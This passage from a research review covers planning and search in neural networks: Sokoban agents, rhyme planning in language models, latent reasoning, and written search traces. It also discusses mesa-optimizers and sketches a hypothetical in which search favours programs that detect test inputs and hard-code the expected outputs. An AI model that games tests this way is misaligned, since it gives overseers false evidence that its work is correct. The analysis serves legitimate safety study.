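With enough search, the choice of move depends almost entirely on the value estimates, even when they are wrong. The search that generates training data failed to favour the right move in 49 of the forgotten puzzles, mostly because the value output rated the resulting position as lost. The policy's caution may protect against overrated moves, but this is an inference, since the researchers studied puzzles in which the bold move is correct. It is consistent with the Stratego result, where a search did better when a penalty kept it close to the original policy.

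### A Sokoban network that forms plans

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small warehouse. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level impossible.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network design that plays Sokoban unusually well. It has three layers, each of which keeps a memory for every square of the board and updates it using the memories of neighbouring squares. Before each action the network runs through all three layers three times, for nine steps of processing, and its memory carries over to the next turn. Training is *model-free*, meaning the network learns from reward without a built-in model of the game or a search program.

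Early evidence from the network's behaviour suggested that it plans. Showing it the opening position ten times before it acts raises its solve rate by 4.7%. The extra time would help a planner, but it might also help a network that needs longer to finish some other calculation.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter definition, under which an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses the results to guide what it does. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The probes read only the 32 activations that a layer stores for that square, yet they did far better than probes that read the board directly.

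When drawn as arrows on the board, the answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets, often several at a time. This resembles *bidirectional search*, a standard method that looks for a path from both ends at once. When a direct route turned out to be blocked, a longer one replaced it. When the researchers forced the agent to stand still for its first five turns, the arrows became steadily better predictions of its later actions.

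The arrows also affect the agent's behaviour. Bush and colleagues built levels where the agent would normally take a short route over a long one. They then adjusted the activations so that the short route read as "never" and the arrows at the start of the long route pointed along it. With changes to the final layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size worked in 27.8% of cases for walking and 4.1% for boxes. Changes to the first layer had less effect on boxes, working in 56.2% of cases, compared with 31.5% for random changes.

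The case is weakest on evaluation, the second of their three requirements. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mainly from selected examples in which a better route replaces a bad one. Researchers had to look more closely at the network's weights to show what causes the replacement.

### How the network builds and prunes a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. Its three layers contain 96 *channels*, each holding one number for every square. The researchers inspected all of them and found that 59, which they call *path channels*, store the plan directly. For example, a high number on a square in a "box down" channel means that the agent will push a box down from that square. Some path channels cover the next ten or so steps and others cover later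 moves, so two boxes can cross the same square at different times without their plans interfering.

Suppose a box has to go two squares down and two to the right. The network first activates a few path squares next to the box and the target. Learned connections between neighbouring squares then extend the path forward from the box and backward from the target. Connections that continue straight are stronger than those that turn, so the agent tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

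Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. When a route runs into an obstacle, the same connections that extended the route carry the negative number back along it and erase its last few steps. This is a form of backtracking, and it lets an alternative route emerge.

If two routes leave the box in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger stays active. The researchers tested this in a level where going down first and going right first were equally good. Both routes were active at the start, but soon only one was. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

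To measure how much the network depends on the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information these channels carried over from earlier turns, while letting the network recompute what it could from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because there are more than 37 path channels, they also tested random sets of 37 of them, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

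The researchers also used this explanation to improve the network. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and long routes tended to fade. When they multiplied the strength of the extending connections by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 by 40 level. They found similar mechanisms in four more networks, each trained from a different random start.

Changing the player's route through the path channels altered the agent's next action as intended in 53% of trials, compared with 21% for changes based on earlier probes. Taufeeque and colleagues think the earlier probes relied partly on channels that correlate with the plan without causing it.

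Sokoban suits this kind of planning because a push affects only neighbouring squares and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network with a more ordinary design. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer

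Taufeeque and colleagues say their work settles the question of whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist, because this network is one. A mesa-optimizer must have both an internal search and a learned objective that the search serves.

There is a strong case that the network searches. At decision time, it represents several routes, prunes some and keeps the strongest. It grows fragments of routes in parallel and settles conflicts square by square, whereas a textbook planner would assemble complete plans and score each one. Its choice still comes from a competition between options that it generates for the current level. Bush and colleagues also found that their agent revised its plans when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, which memorized responses would hardly explain.

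The case for a learned objective is less clear. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to a *Q function*, which estimates the future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. The numbers in these channels behave like estimates of value in that targets produce positive numbers and obstacles negative ones, both spread along the routes, and the network chooses the direction with the highest number.

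The numbers in the path channels don't track the reward that the network was trained on. Each step reduced that reward by 0.1, so shorter solutions earned more, but the numbers are no lower for a long route. The network still usually takes the shorter route, because routes grow at a limited speed and the shorter one tends to connect first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. When routes tie, the choice also depends on built-in biases, such as a slight preference for pushing down over pushing right.

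A sceptic could therefore say that the network has a good procedure for connecting boxes to targets but no separate objective. In a navigation program, an engineer can switch from minimizing minutes to minimizing miles without changing the search. In this network, the same numbers are both the plan and its score, and the preference for short routes is a side effect of how fast plans grow. Taufeeque and colleagues can reply that a learned objective needn't be stored separately, and that this network reliably favours routes that put boxes on targets and rejects those that don't. Changing which squares the network internally represents as targets would be a sharper test. If the same machinery then planned routes to the new squares, that would support their reading.

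Even on the generous reading, the network puts little optimization pressure on its objective. It chooses among a handful of routes on a small board, and a route scores highly mainly by connecting a box to a target, which is usually real progress. Its one known value error adds a few steps to its solution, but the error has the form that Hubinger and colleagues predicted. On nearly all training levels, the first route to connect is also the shortest, so training did little to distinguish the two criteria. The difference appeared only when researchers looked for a level where the two diverge.

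## Planning inside language models

A language model has no board-shaped memory in which to represent a route, as the Sokoban network does, but it might still select a later word in advance and generate the words before it to fit. Researchers can conveniently look for this in rhyming verse, because the rhyme comes at the end of the line and they know roughly what it has to be.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

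*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." They had expected it to improvise by starting a sensible line about hunger and choosing a rhyme at the end.

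Researchers studied a language model as it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They broke the model's activations down into *features*, patterns of activity that each tend to respond to one concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

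When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end the line on "habit" instead and changed the earlier words to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit." In the original line, the "rabbit" features had helped to produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

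This is strong evidence that the model can choose a word in advance and write towards it, but not that it usually does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some features. They also chose their examples from cases where their method worked, and the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

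### Forward and backward planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) generalizes the rabbit example into a definition of planning with two conditions. *Forward planning* requires an internal representation of a word or concept that causes the model to produce it at some point after the next word. *Backward planning* requires the same representation to shape the words in between so that they lead up to the planned one.

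Decoding a future word from the activations satisfies neither condition. A model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 needs no plan, but a probe could predict its output many steps ahead. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had two models guess the heights of randomly chosen people, one after another. Late in the list, the activations accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the height guessed three guesses later in one model, and almost all of it in the other. Yan and colleagues interpret this as planning. But the models always chose the most likely next word, and a list that had settled into a repeating pattern would give the same result.

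A representation may cause a later word without any backward planning. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" later. But the next word, "is", would be the same whatever the capital was, so the model need not have chosen it to lead to "Austin".

Hanna and Ameisen therefore looked for cases where an early word depends on a later one. They gave models the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". The model has to write "an" first, but "an" is right only because "accountant" follows. They tested the open Qwen-3 models, which range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and examined the features of those with up to 14 billion (14B).

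In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote "a" or "an", and they activated other features that promote "an". When the researchers deleted the "accountant" features and the matching features for other professions, the model became less likely to write "an". Where a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying the strength of these features by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which models use by default.

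The "accountant" features make the word "an" more likely mostly through intermediate features, rather than through a fixed, direct association. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened them while freezing all the other features, the effect was much weaker. The model might instead store "an accountant" as a single unit, but this is less plausible for a second task, in which the number of dogs falls from five to one and the model has to write "there is" before "1".

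Only models with at least 14B parameters succeeded consistently. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a". The 4B and 8B models fell in between. They had similar planning features, but far fewer were active when the models failed. On the dog problems, the smaller models could compute that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog", because the answer didn't influence the verb.

### Whether small models plan their rhymes

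Planning a couplet's rhyme requires looking further ahead than choosing "an" before "accountant". Qwen-3 14B produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but according to Hanna and Ameisen, it usually begins the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that detect the approaching line ending cause it to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find similar improvisation in Claude.

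When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme sound that the 8B and 14B models stored at the end of the first line, the models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they didn't help produce it. With the replacement still in place, the model was no more likely to use the new rhyme after the changed words than after the original ones. The 14B model sometimes planned a short phrase, such as "in the night", but seldom anything longer.

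In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models from four families, with 1B to 32B parameters, and reported implicit planning in all of them. They computed the average difference in activations between lines ending in, say, "-ick" and lines ending in "-ain", and added it at a single position at the end of the first line of a couplet. In most models, the second line then rhymed with the new ending about as reliably as it normally rhymed with the original one.

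To test for backward planning, researchers took the second lines of couplets that a model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They removed the last word and the first line of the couplet, then asked the model to fill the gap. Without the first line, only the words before the gap can suggest a rhyme. All the models chose a word with the right rhyme more often than chance. In a separate question-answering test, steering a model towards a different noun also changed its choice between "a" and "an".

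The two papers disagree mostly about how to define planning. Maar and colleagues count any influence above chance as backward planning, whereas Hanna and Ameisen ask whether the lead-up clearly favours the planned rhyme. Both find that planning is weaker in smaller models and that an expected noun can influence the choice of article even in models that often get the article wrong. Their couplet results are also compatible. Hanna and Ameisen left the new rhyme in place while the model filled in the last word, which pushed the model towards that rhyme whatever the lead-up was, so a small extra effect from the lead-up would be easy to miss. Maar and colleagues removed every clue except the lead-up, which makes their test more sensitive, but a model can pass it by preparing only the last two or three words.

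The switch of rhymes also doesn't establish that the model plans ahead. A model with no plan could look back at the end of the first line only when it needs a rhyme, and changing the sound stored there would still change the rhyme. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a plan from a memory of the word at the end of the first line.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared two positions in couplets, the last word of the first line and the line break after it, across 14 models from three families. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme and counted how often the model adopted that rhyme.

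| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Ma and Rui found that only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. About halfway through its layers, five attention heads copy the rhyme there from the end of the first line, and the model uses this copy when generating later words. The other models rely on the last word of the first line instead, even where a probe can detect the rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, but Maar and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B was one of the few models they could steer at the line break.

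Even in Gemma, the information that moves to the line break is about a rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found something more specific in Claude, features for a particular word that was not in the prompt.

### How far ahead larger models look

Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model than Haiku, also seems to choose its rhymes early. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, from May 2026, presents a method that translates activations into readable text. For one couplet, the method produced explanations that describe Opus 4.6 planning in advance to end on "rabbit". Translating activations is still a form of decoding, so showing that the plan has an effect requires an intervention.

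How far models look ahead depends heavily on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch and measured how much information their activations before the first output word shared with their activations at later words. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth within ten words. When the models had to find a path through a network of nodes, it stayed high along the whole path. For short paths, it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first, as expected if the models worked backwards from the goal.

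Larger models can also fail to plan far ahead when a problem takes many steps. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer from a model's activations while it wrote out its reasoning. One task was to decide whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. In a 7B model trained for such tasks, the probes did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, and then their accuracy passed 90%. Qwen3-32B showed a similar pattern. On easier questions, the probes often picked up an early hint of the answer, which Xu and colleagues attribute to pattern-matching rather than a precise plan.

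Hanna and Ameisen suggest why planning is weak in these models. In ordinary training on text, a model that fails to write "an" still sees the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so the penalty for not preparing is small. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, which may teach it to plan. Maar and colleagues found more planning in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, though instruction tuning differs from base training in many ways. If the suggestion is right, results from small open models will underestimate how much today's strongest models plan, which receive far more reinforcement learning.

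### Models that reason in hidden loops

Some experimental models can reason at length without generating text. Huginn, a 3.5B-parameter model, passes its hidden state through the same four layers repeatedly before it answers. Its developers randomly varied the number of loops during training, so its output layers can turn the state after any loop into an answer. This lets researchers see what Huginn would have answered if it had stopped earlier.

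In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) followed Huginn's answer probabilities through 30 loops on 260 multiple-choice questions, each with four options in 25 orderings. When asked what starfish are classified as, for example, Huginn first gives the options similar probabilities, then favours "fish", and finally switches to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye call these stages exploration, tentative commitment and backtracking. They counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three loops in a row and a different answer later led for at least three and won, which happened in 32% of cases.

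Huginn's probabilities took 54% more loops to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were absurd. When none of the options was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out to the end. In 72% of the reversals, the answer Huginn switched away from was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, as "fish" is to "starfish". Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but a third is fairer because their breakdown covers only the three wrong options.

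Only 52% of the reversals ended on the right answer, so they were less successful than the word "backtracking" suggests. Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34% higher in cases with backtracking and conclude that revising makes the model more accurate. But the questions that led to reversals may have differed from the others in ways that also affected accuracy. The breakdown leaves out reversals that abandoned a correct answer, so it doesn't show how often revising did harm.

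It is also debatable whether this is search. A calculation that gradually accumulates evidence, without exploring or reconsidering options, would produce similar curves in Huginn, just as the lead can change hands on election night as votes are counted. Cui and Ye watched the probabilities change but didn't intervene on the hidden state to find out why. The question also supplied all four options, so Huginn didn't have to generate any. They tested only one fairly small model, on questions they wrote for the purpose.

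Coconut and CODI are training methods that replace written reasoning steps with hidden states, which the model feeds back to itself as input. Earlier researchers had argued that Coconut solves logic puzzles by following many paths at once. On one set of puzzles, a small Coconut model scored 98%, compared with 76% for a model that answered directly. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) found that the models almost always gave the same answers to the logic puzzles when the hidden reasoning was removed. They then trained single models that could answer with or without hidden reasoning. For Coconut, the advantage of hidden reasoning disappeared, so it had probably come from the training rather than from a search while answering.

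The hidden steps did matter in arithmetic, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe could often read the expected intermediate results from them, such as 30 and 40 on the way to 70. That looks like step-by-step calculation along a single path. The model may still do some search while it processes the question, but this experiment didn't test that. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) adds that hidden steps can contain information about the task even when altering them has little effect on the text that follows.

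### Candidates without a scorer

A planned word alone doesn't amount to explicit search, which would also require the model to score several options by some learned standard.

Claude's couplet comes closest to explicit search, because "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break. But Lindsey and colleagues don't describe any part of the model that rates the line each word would lead to. Claude may have chosen "rabbit" because the first line mentions a carrot. A model can select the word with the strongest associations without estimating how good the result will be.

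Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found further evidence that models represent alternatives. Each of their path puzzles had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. When a model trained in the usual way gave one correct path, its earlier activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct path as with the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45. The model may have considered both solutions, or it may just have worked out which nodes connect to the goal, which would also distinguish the correct paths from the decoy. The measurements are correlations, so they can't show that the unused path affected the choice.

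Options that a model rejects are especially hard to study. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for traces of routes that a language model had not taken. But a probe that can identify the chosen route may be able to infer the unchosen one by elimination, even if the model does not represent it. A later experiment used matched pairs of puzzles designed to remove this clue, and the probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. Sion does not conclude that the representations are absent, since a different probe might find them.

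A more direct test would look, in a case like "rabbit" and "habit", for an internal estimate of how well each ending would work. If swapping the two estimates reversed the choice without changing the words' associations with the first line, the model would be choosing by a learned score. Even then, the optimization pressure on that score would be small. By the best-of-$N$ formula, picking the better of two candidates applies at most $\ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.19$ nats, about a tenth of the figure for best-of-16.

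## Written reasoning as a form of search

A language model that writes out its reasoning can name several options, judge each one, and go back when one fails. Such a search is hard to detect inside the network, but in written reasoning the rejected options stay in the text, so researchers can study them without a probe.

### The parts of a search

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, break search down into a few operations that a model can carry out in words. They use the number game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With the numbers 3, 4, 7 and 8 and the target 44, an invented chain of thought might run like this:

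| Text | Operation |
|---|---|
| Try 4 × 8 = 32. | Proposing |
| That leaves 3 and 7 to make the other 12, but 3 + 7 is only 10 and 3 × 7 is 21. | Evaluating |
| Go back to the start. | Backtracking |
| Try 7 × 8 = 56, which is 12 too high. | Proposing and evaluating |
| 3 × 4 = 12, and 56 − 12 = 44, so use this one. | Checking the goal and choosing |

A chain of thought that contained only the last two steps would reach the same answer by a single path. It would show no rejected options, so the text would contain no comparison between options. Checking the answer at the end would add a comparison only if the check failed and the model then tried something else.

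Choosing an answer is easy in Countdown because the model can stop at the first one that hits the target. If independent attempts succeed with probability $p$, repeating them until one succeeds moves the distribution of answers $\ln(1/p)$ nats from the baseline. For $p=2\%$ this is 3.9 nats, slightly more than best-of-100. This process selects only for passing the check, which is harmless when the check is exact. In the middle of a board game there is usually no exact check, so the model has to rank its options by its own judgment, which can be wrong.

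A written search can also leave some operations out of the text. Gandhi and colleagues used search records that list each position, each return to an earlier one and each check of the goal. The records don't include any estimate of how promising a position is, so a reader can see what the search explored but not why it explored one option before another.

### How models learn to search in writing

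The researchers produced these records by running search programs with 12 strategies on 500,000 Countdown problems and writing out each search as text, including dead ends. Only 57% of the searches reached the target. The researchers then trained a language model with 250 million parameters on this text and a second model on clean solutions to the same problems. The first model solved 51.27% of new problems and the second solved 25.73%, although the second had been trained on almost twice as many correct solutions.

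The model trained on searches learned something more flexible than a copy of one search program. It didn't closely follow any of the 12 strategies, and after further training that rewarded correct answers, it solved about 4% of a set of problems that none of the 12 could solve.

Most language models never train on records like these, but reinforcement learning can produce a similar habit in a model that already shows some of it. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already checked its work and backed out of failed attempts much more often than Llama.

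To test whether these habits made the difference, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples that contained backtracking. The same reinforcement learning then brought it up to Qwen's level. Examples with wrong final answers worked as well, as long as they showed the right habits. Fine-tuning on filler text of the same length left Llama at 30 to 35%, so more room to write wasn't enough.

Rewarding correct answers can make a model backtrack more often, but only if it already backtracks sometimes. Suppose one attempt at a problem succeeds 20% of the time. A model that backtracks after a failure and makes up to three attempts succeeds 49% of the time. If the model backtracks in 10% of its traces, then 21% of its correct traces contain backtracking. Training it to imitate its correct traces raises the share of backtracking to 21%, and a second round raises it to 40%.

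The habits that training strengthens depend on the task. On Countdown, models that had learned all four of the habits studied responded to reward by checking and backtracking more, and by setting subgoals and working backwards from the target less. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks, such as programming or creative writing, to favour different habits.

### Search as a learned habit

These results make explicit search and amortized policies harder to distinguish. An amortized policy produces each step, including "go back to the start", which it learned to output in certain situations. Together, the steps in a trace form an explicit search. The chess model that Schultz and colleagues trained to write out its own search tree also fits both descriptions.

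Training can introduce errors into a written search because it shapes which options the model generates, how long it pursues each one, and what criteria it uses to stop. If training rewarded answers for looking right, the model may have learned to stop searching once it finds an answer that looks right, even when it could consider more options.

### Search trees from a board game

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how language models search when playing four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers ran a tournament of 1,404 games among 27 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Many companies show only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 models whose full traces were available.

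GPT-5 converted 9,696 of these traces into trees. Each first-level node is a move considered in the trace, each node below it is an expected reply from the opponent, and so on. As a check, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's tree matched exactly in 75% of them, and most of the mismatches were small.

The trees were wide and shallow. In the hand-made set, the average trace considered 5.7 first moves but only 1.3 replies and 1.2 moves beyond those. The models' average maximum depth was 1.78 plies (a *ply* is one move by one player), with a range of 1.00 to 3.48 across models.

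Models that built larger trees won more games, but this could be because better models write more. The comparison is cleaner for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which played with the same weights at medium and high reasoning effort. At high effort, it built larger trees and won more often. More reasoning therefore helped, though the extra text may have improved the model's reading of the board as well as its search.

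Breadth, the number of first moves considered, predicted a model's win rate even after the researchers controlled for depth, but depth did not significantly predict it once they controlled for breadth ($p=0.82$). With only 14 data points, several from the same family of models, this is weak evidence that depth has no effect and better evidence that breadth matters.

Even the broad searches put only modest optimization pressure on the models' judgment. If the candidates were independent draws from a model's habits, picking the best of six would apply about 0.96 nats of pressure, roughly half as much as picking the best of 16. In models that considered few moves, the moves considered largely predicted the one played, so habit had mostly determined the choice before any comparison began.

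### How deeply people plan

People seem to look much further ahead in the same game. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, estimated a depth of 4 to 6 plies. As Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues explain in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, nobody can observe human planning directly, so researchers infer it by fitting a model to people's choices. The 2023 model grew a search tree, dropped unpromising branches and sometimes overlooked features of the board.

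The estimate of 4 to 6 plies is probably too high. It contradicts what the players said, and it falls if the fitted model stops searching once its decision is unlikely to change. The later moves in these plans are also vaguer than the first few. The figure of 1.78 is based only on moves that the language model wrote in its traces, while the estimate of 4 to 6 is based on inferences about what the players were thinking.

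Deeper planning accounts for only part of what people gain from practice. Over five sessions, 30 players improved by 90 Elo points, and van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking less. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, theory favours deep search in large trees, but sampling broadly is slightly better for a planner that can examine only a few options. A shallow search may therefore suit the language models, whose traces contained about eight moves each.

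### Whether the deeper moves affect the choice

The most surprising claim by Chen and colleagues is that models write out deeper moves and then ignore them. To test this, they compared several rules for predicting a model's move from its tree. Each rule uses a score $h(s)$ that counts lines of pieces in position $s$ and gives extra credit for pieces near the centre. The most general rule assigns a position with further moves below it the value

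$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\, \min_{s'} V(s')$$

when the opponent moves next, where $s'$ ranges over the replies in the tree. When the player moves next, a maximum replaces the minimum. With $\gamma=1$ only the ends of the lines count, and with $\gamma=0$ the player ignores everything after its own next move.

Suppose move A leads to a position scored 5, but the trace includes a reply that reduces the score to −4. Move B leads to a position scored 3, which the best reply reduces to 2. A player with $\gamma=1$ chooses B, while one with $\gamma$ below 0.25 chooses A.

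The best fit had $\gamma$ close to zero for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where the rules with $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=1$ disagreed and one was right, the short-sighted $\gamma=0$ rule was right 1,236 times and the $\gamma=1$ rule 512 times. With a more general score in place of $h$, $\gamma$ was still zero for ten models but between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three.

Even a "short-sighted" player that ignores all written replies can recognize that three enemy pieces in a row are dangerous, because $h$ counts the opponent's unblocked lines. The fit also tests only one way of using the deeper moves. The rule would poorly describe a model that looks ahead only to reject moves that lose immediately.

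Chen and colleagues therefore also edited the traces of three models. They removed selected paragraphs from each trace and had the model choose its move again from what was left. The table gives the share of turns on which each model changed its choice.

| What the researchers removed or restored | Moves changed |
|---|---|
| Removed the final decision | 0.0 to 2.1% |
| Also removed everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% |
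| Removed the final decision and the longest discussion of another move | 1.2%, 0.0% and 0.4% |
| Restored paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5% and 4.5% |
| Also restored paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1% and 2.4% |

The discussion of the chosen move clearly matters, and the paragraphs about first moves are nearly enough to preserve the choice. But these paragraphs can contain conclusions the model reached by looking ahead. If the model works through five plies and then writes that the upper left square wins, the conclusion mentions only a first move, so the researchers restore it. The model also had at most 64 tokens to answer, too few to redo the analysis. The experiment shows that models don't need to reread their deeper analysis when they choose, but they may still have needed it to reach the conclusions they do reread.

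### Go problems with one right move

*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied written search in life-and-death problems from Go, where the player must find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. Models attempted 600 problems twice, once choosing from four possible first moves, where guessing scores 25%, and once without any moves to choose from. For comparison, the researchers ran an unguided tree search and KataGo, a strong Go program that guides its search with a neural network.

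| System | Easy, four options | Easy, open | Hard, four options | Hard, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 65% | 33% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52% | 27.8% | 34% | 4.4% |
| Unguided tree search | 33% | 5% | 22% | 1% |
| KataGo | 97% | 49% | 58% | 43% |

Most models did far worse when they had to propose the candidate moves themselves, so proposing good moves is a large part of the difficulty. Kimi K2.5 solved 27.8% of the easy open problems with about 25 nodes per trace, while the unguided search solved 5% with trees of about 7,800 nodes. Having learned which moves to consider therefore helped Kimi far more than the extra nodes helped the unguided search.

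Bai and colleagues conclude that the width and depth of a search matter less than finding the right move early and staying with it. Their measure of search efficiency follows accuracy closely, partly because it gives higher scores to models that name the right move first and spend little effort on other moves. A model that always gave the right move immediately and never considered an alternative would score close to 100.

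This doesn't really conflict with the finding that breadth helps in four-in-a-row. A position there may offer several good moves, so considering more of them often turns up a better one. A Go problem usually has one right answer, so a long list of candidates is useless if it leaves that answer out. The typical reading depth of 3 to 5 in TsuGO isn't comparable to the lower figure for four-in-a-row, because TsuGO's trees end in a judgment such as "this wins", which seems to count as a step.

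### Whether the text decides the answer

A trace can look like a search without determining the answer. When Chen and colleagues removed everything about the chosen move from the trace, the models still played that move on 40 to 68% of turns. The notes on the board at the start of the trace may have been enough to suggest it, or the network may have recognized the move without the written discussion.

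Models can also stop writing down parts of a search that they still perform. Late in its training on Countdown, Qwen stopped giving reasons for rejecting a combination, such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", and simply tried one after another until it found one that worked. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that recent models can reason more compactly and change direction without signaling it in words. Counting written alternatives may therefore underestimate how much such a model searches.

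In the editing experiment, removing the discussion of the chosen move often changed the answer, so the text does affect the choice. It supplies many of the options and conclusions that the choice depends on, but the standard the model uses to judge them is mostly in the network, and a reader has to infer it.

### Mathematics, code and exact checks

Board games may be a poor guide to written search in mathematics and programming. A position several moves ahead depends on a guess about what the opponent will do, and the model may also lose track of the pieces. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring positions that far ahead could be a sensible response to unreliable predictions. When a program fails a test, the model has an actual result to act on, so it has better reason to backtrack.

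Models can learn to backtrack from their mistakes. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) used exact checkers to label where small models went wrong, and trained the models to return to the last step from which a solution was still possible. In one task, the model had to find a path through a network while seeing only the exits from its current node, so a legal move could lead to a dead end several steps later. Learning from failures raised the success rate in this task by 72.7 percentage points compared with training on clean solutions alone. The gains were 17 to 18 points in small Sudoku puzzles and 13 in a block-stacking problem.

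The gain was largest in the task where the environment reveals a dead end, whereas in Sudoku the model has to notice its own contradiction. This fits the idea that written search works best when something outside the model exposes its mistakes, but the comparison is only suggestive because the tasks also used different models.

An exact check does not remove the problem of value errors, because it may test the wrong thing. Suppose that 2% of the programs a model proposes pass the tests because they are correct, and 1% pass because they recognize the test inputs and return the expected outputs. A search that keeps backtracking until the tests pass will return a program of the second kind a third of the time, compared with 1% of the time for a single attempt.

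## Selecting the best answer versus training a policy on the same reward model

A developer with an imperfect reward model can use it to select answers by best-of-N, or train the language model on its scores and then take the trained model's first answer. Comparing the two methods on the same reward model is the closest thing to a direct test of whether search exploits the reward model's errors more than an amortized policy does.

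### A reward model that stands in for the truth

The test requires a measure of true quality for a huge number of answers, and paying people to judge them all would cost too much. In 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They optimized a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

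With both methods the gold score rose and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the original policy and the optimized one. The gold scores fitted these curves:

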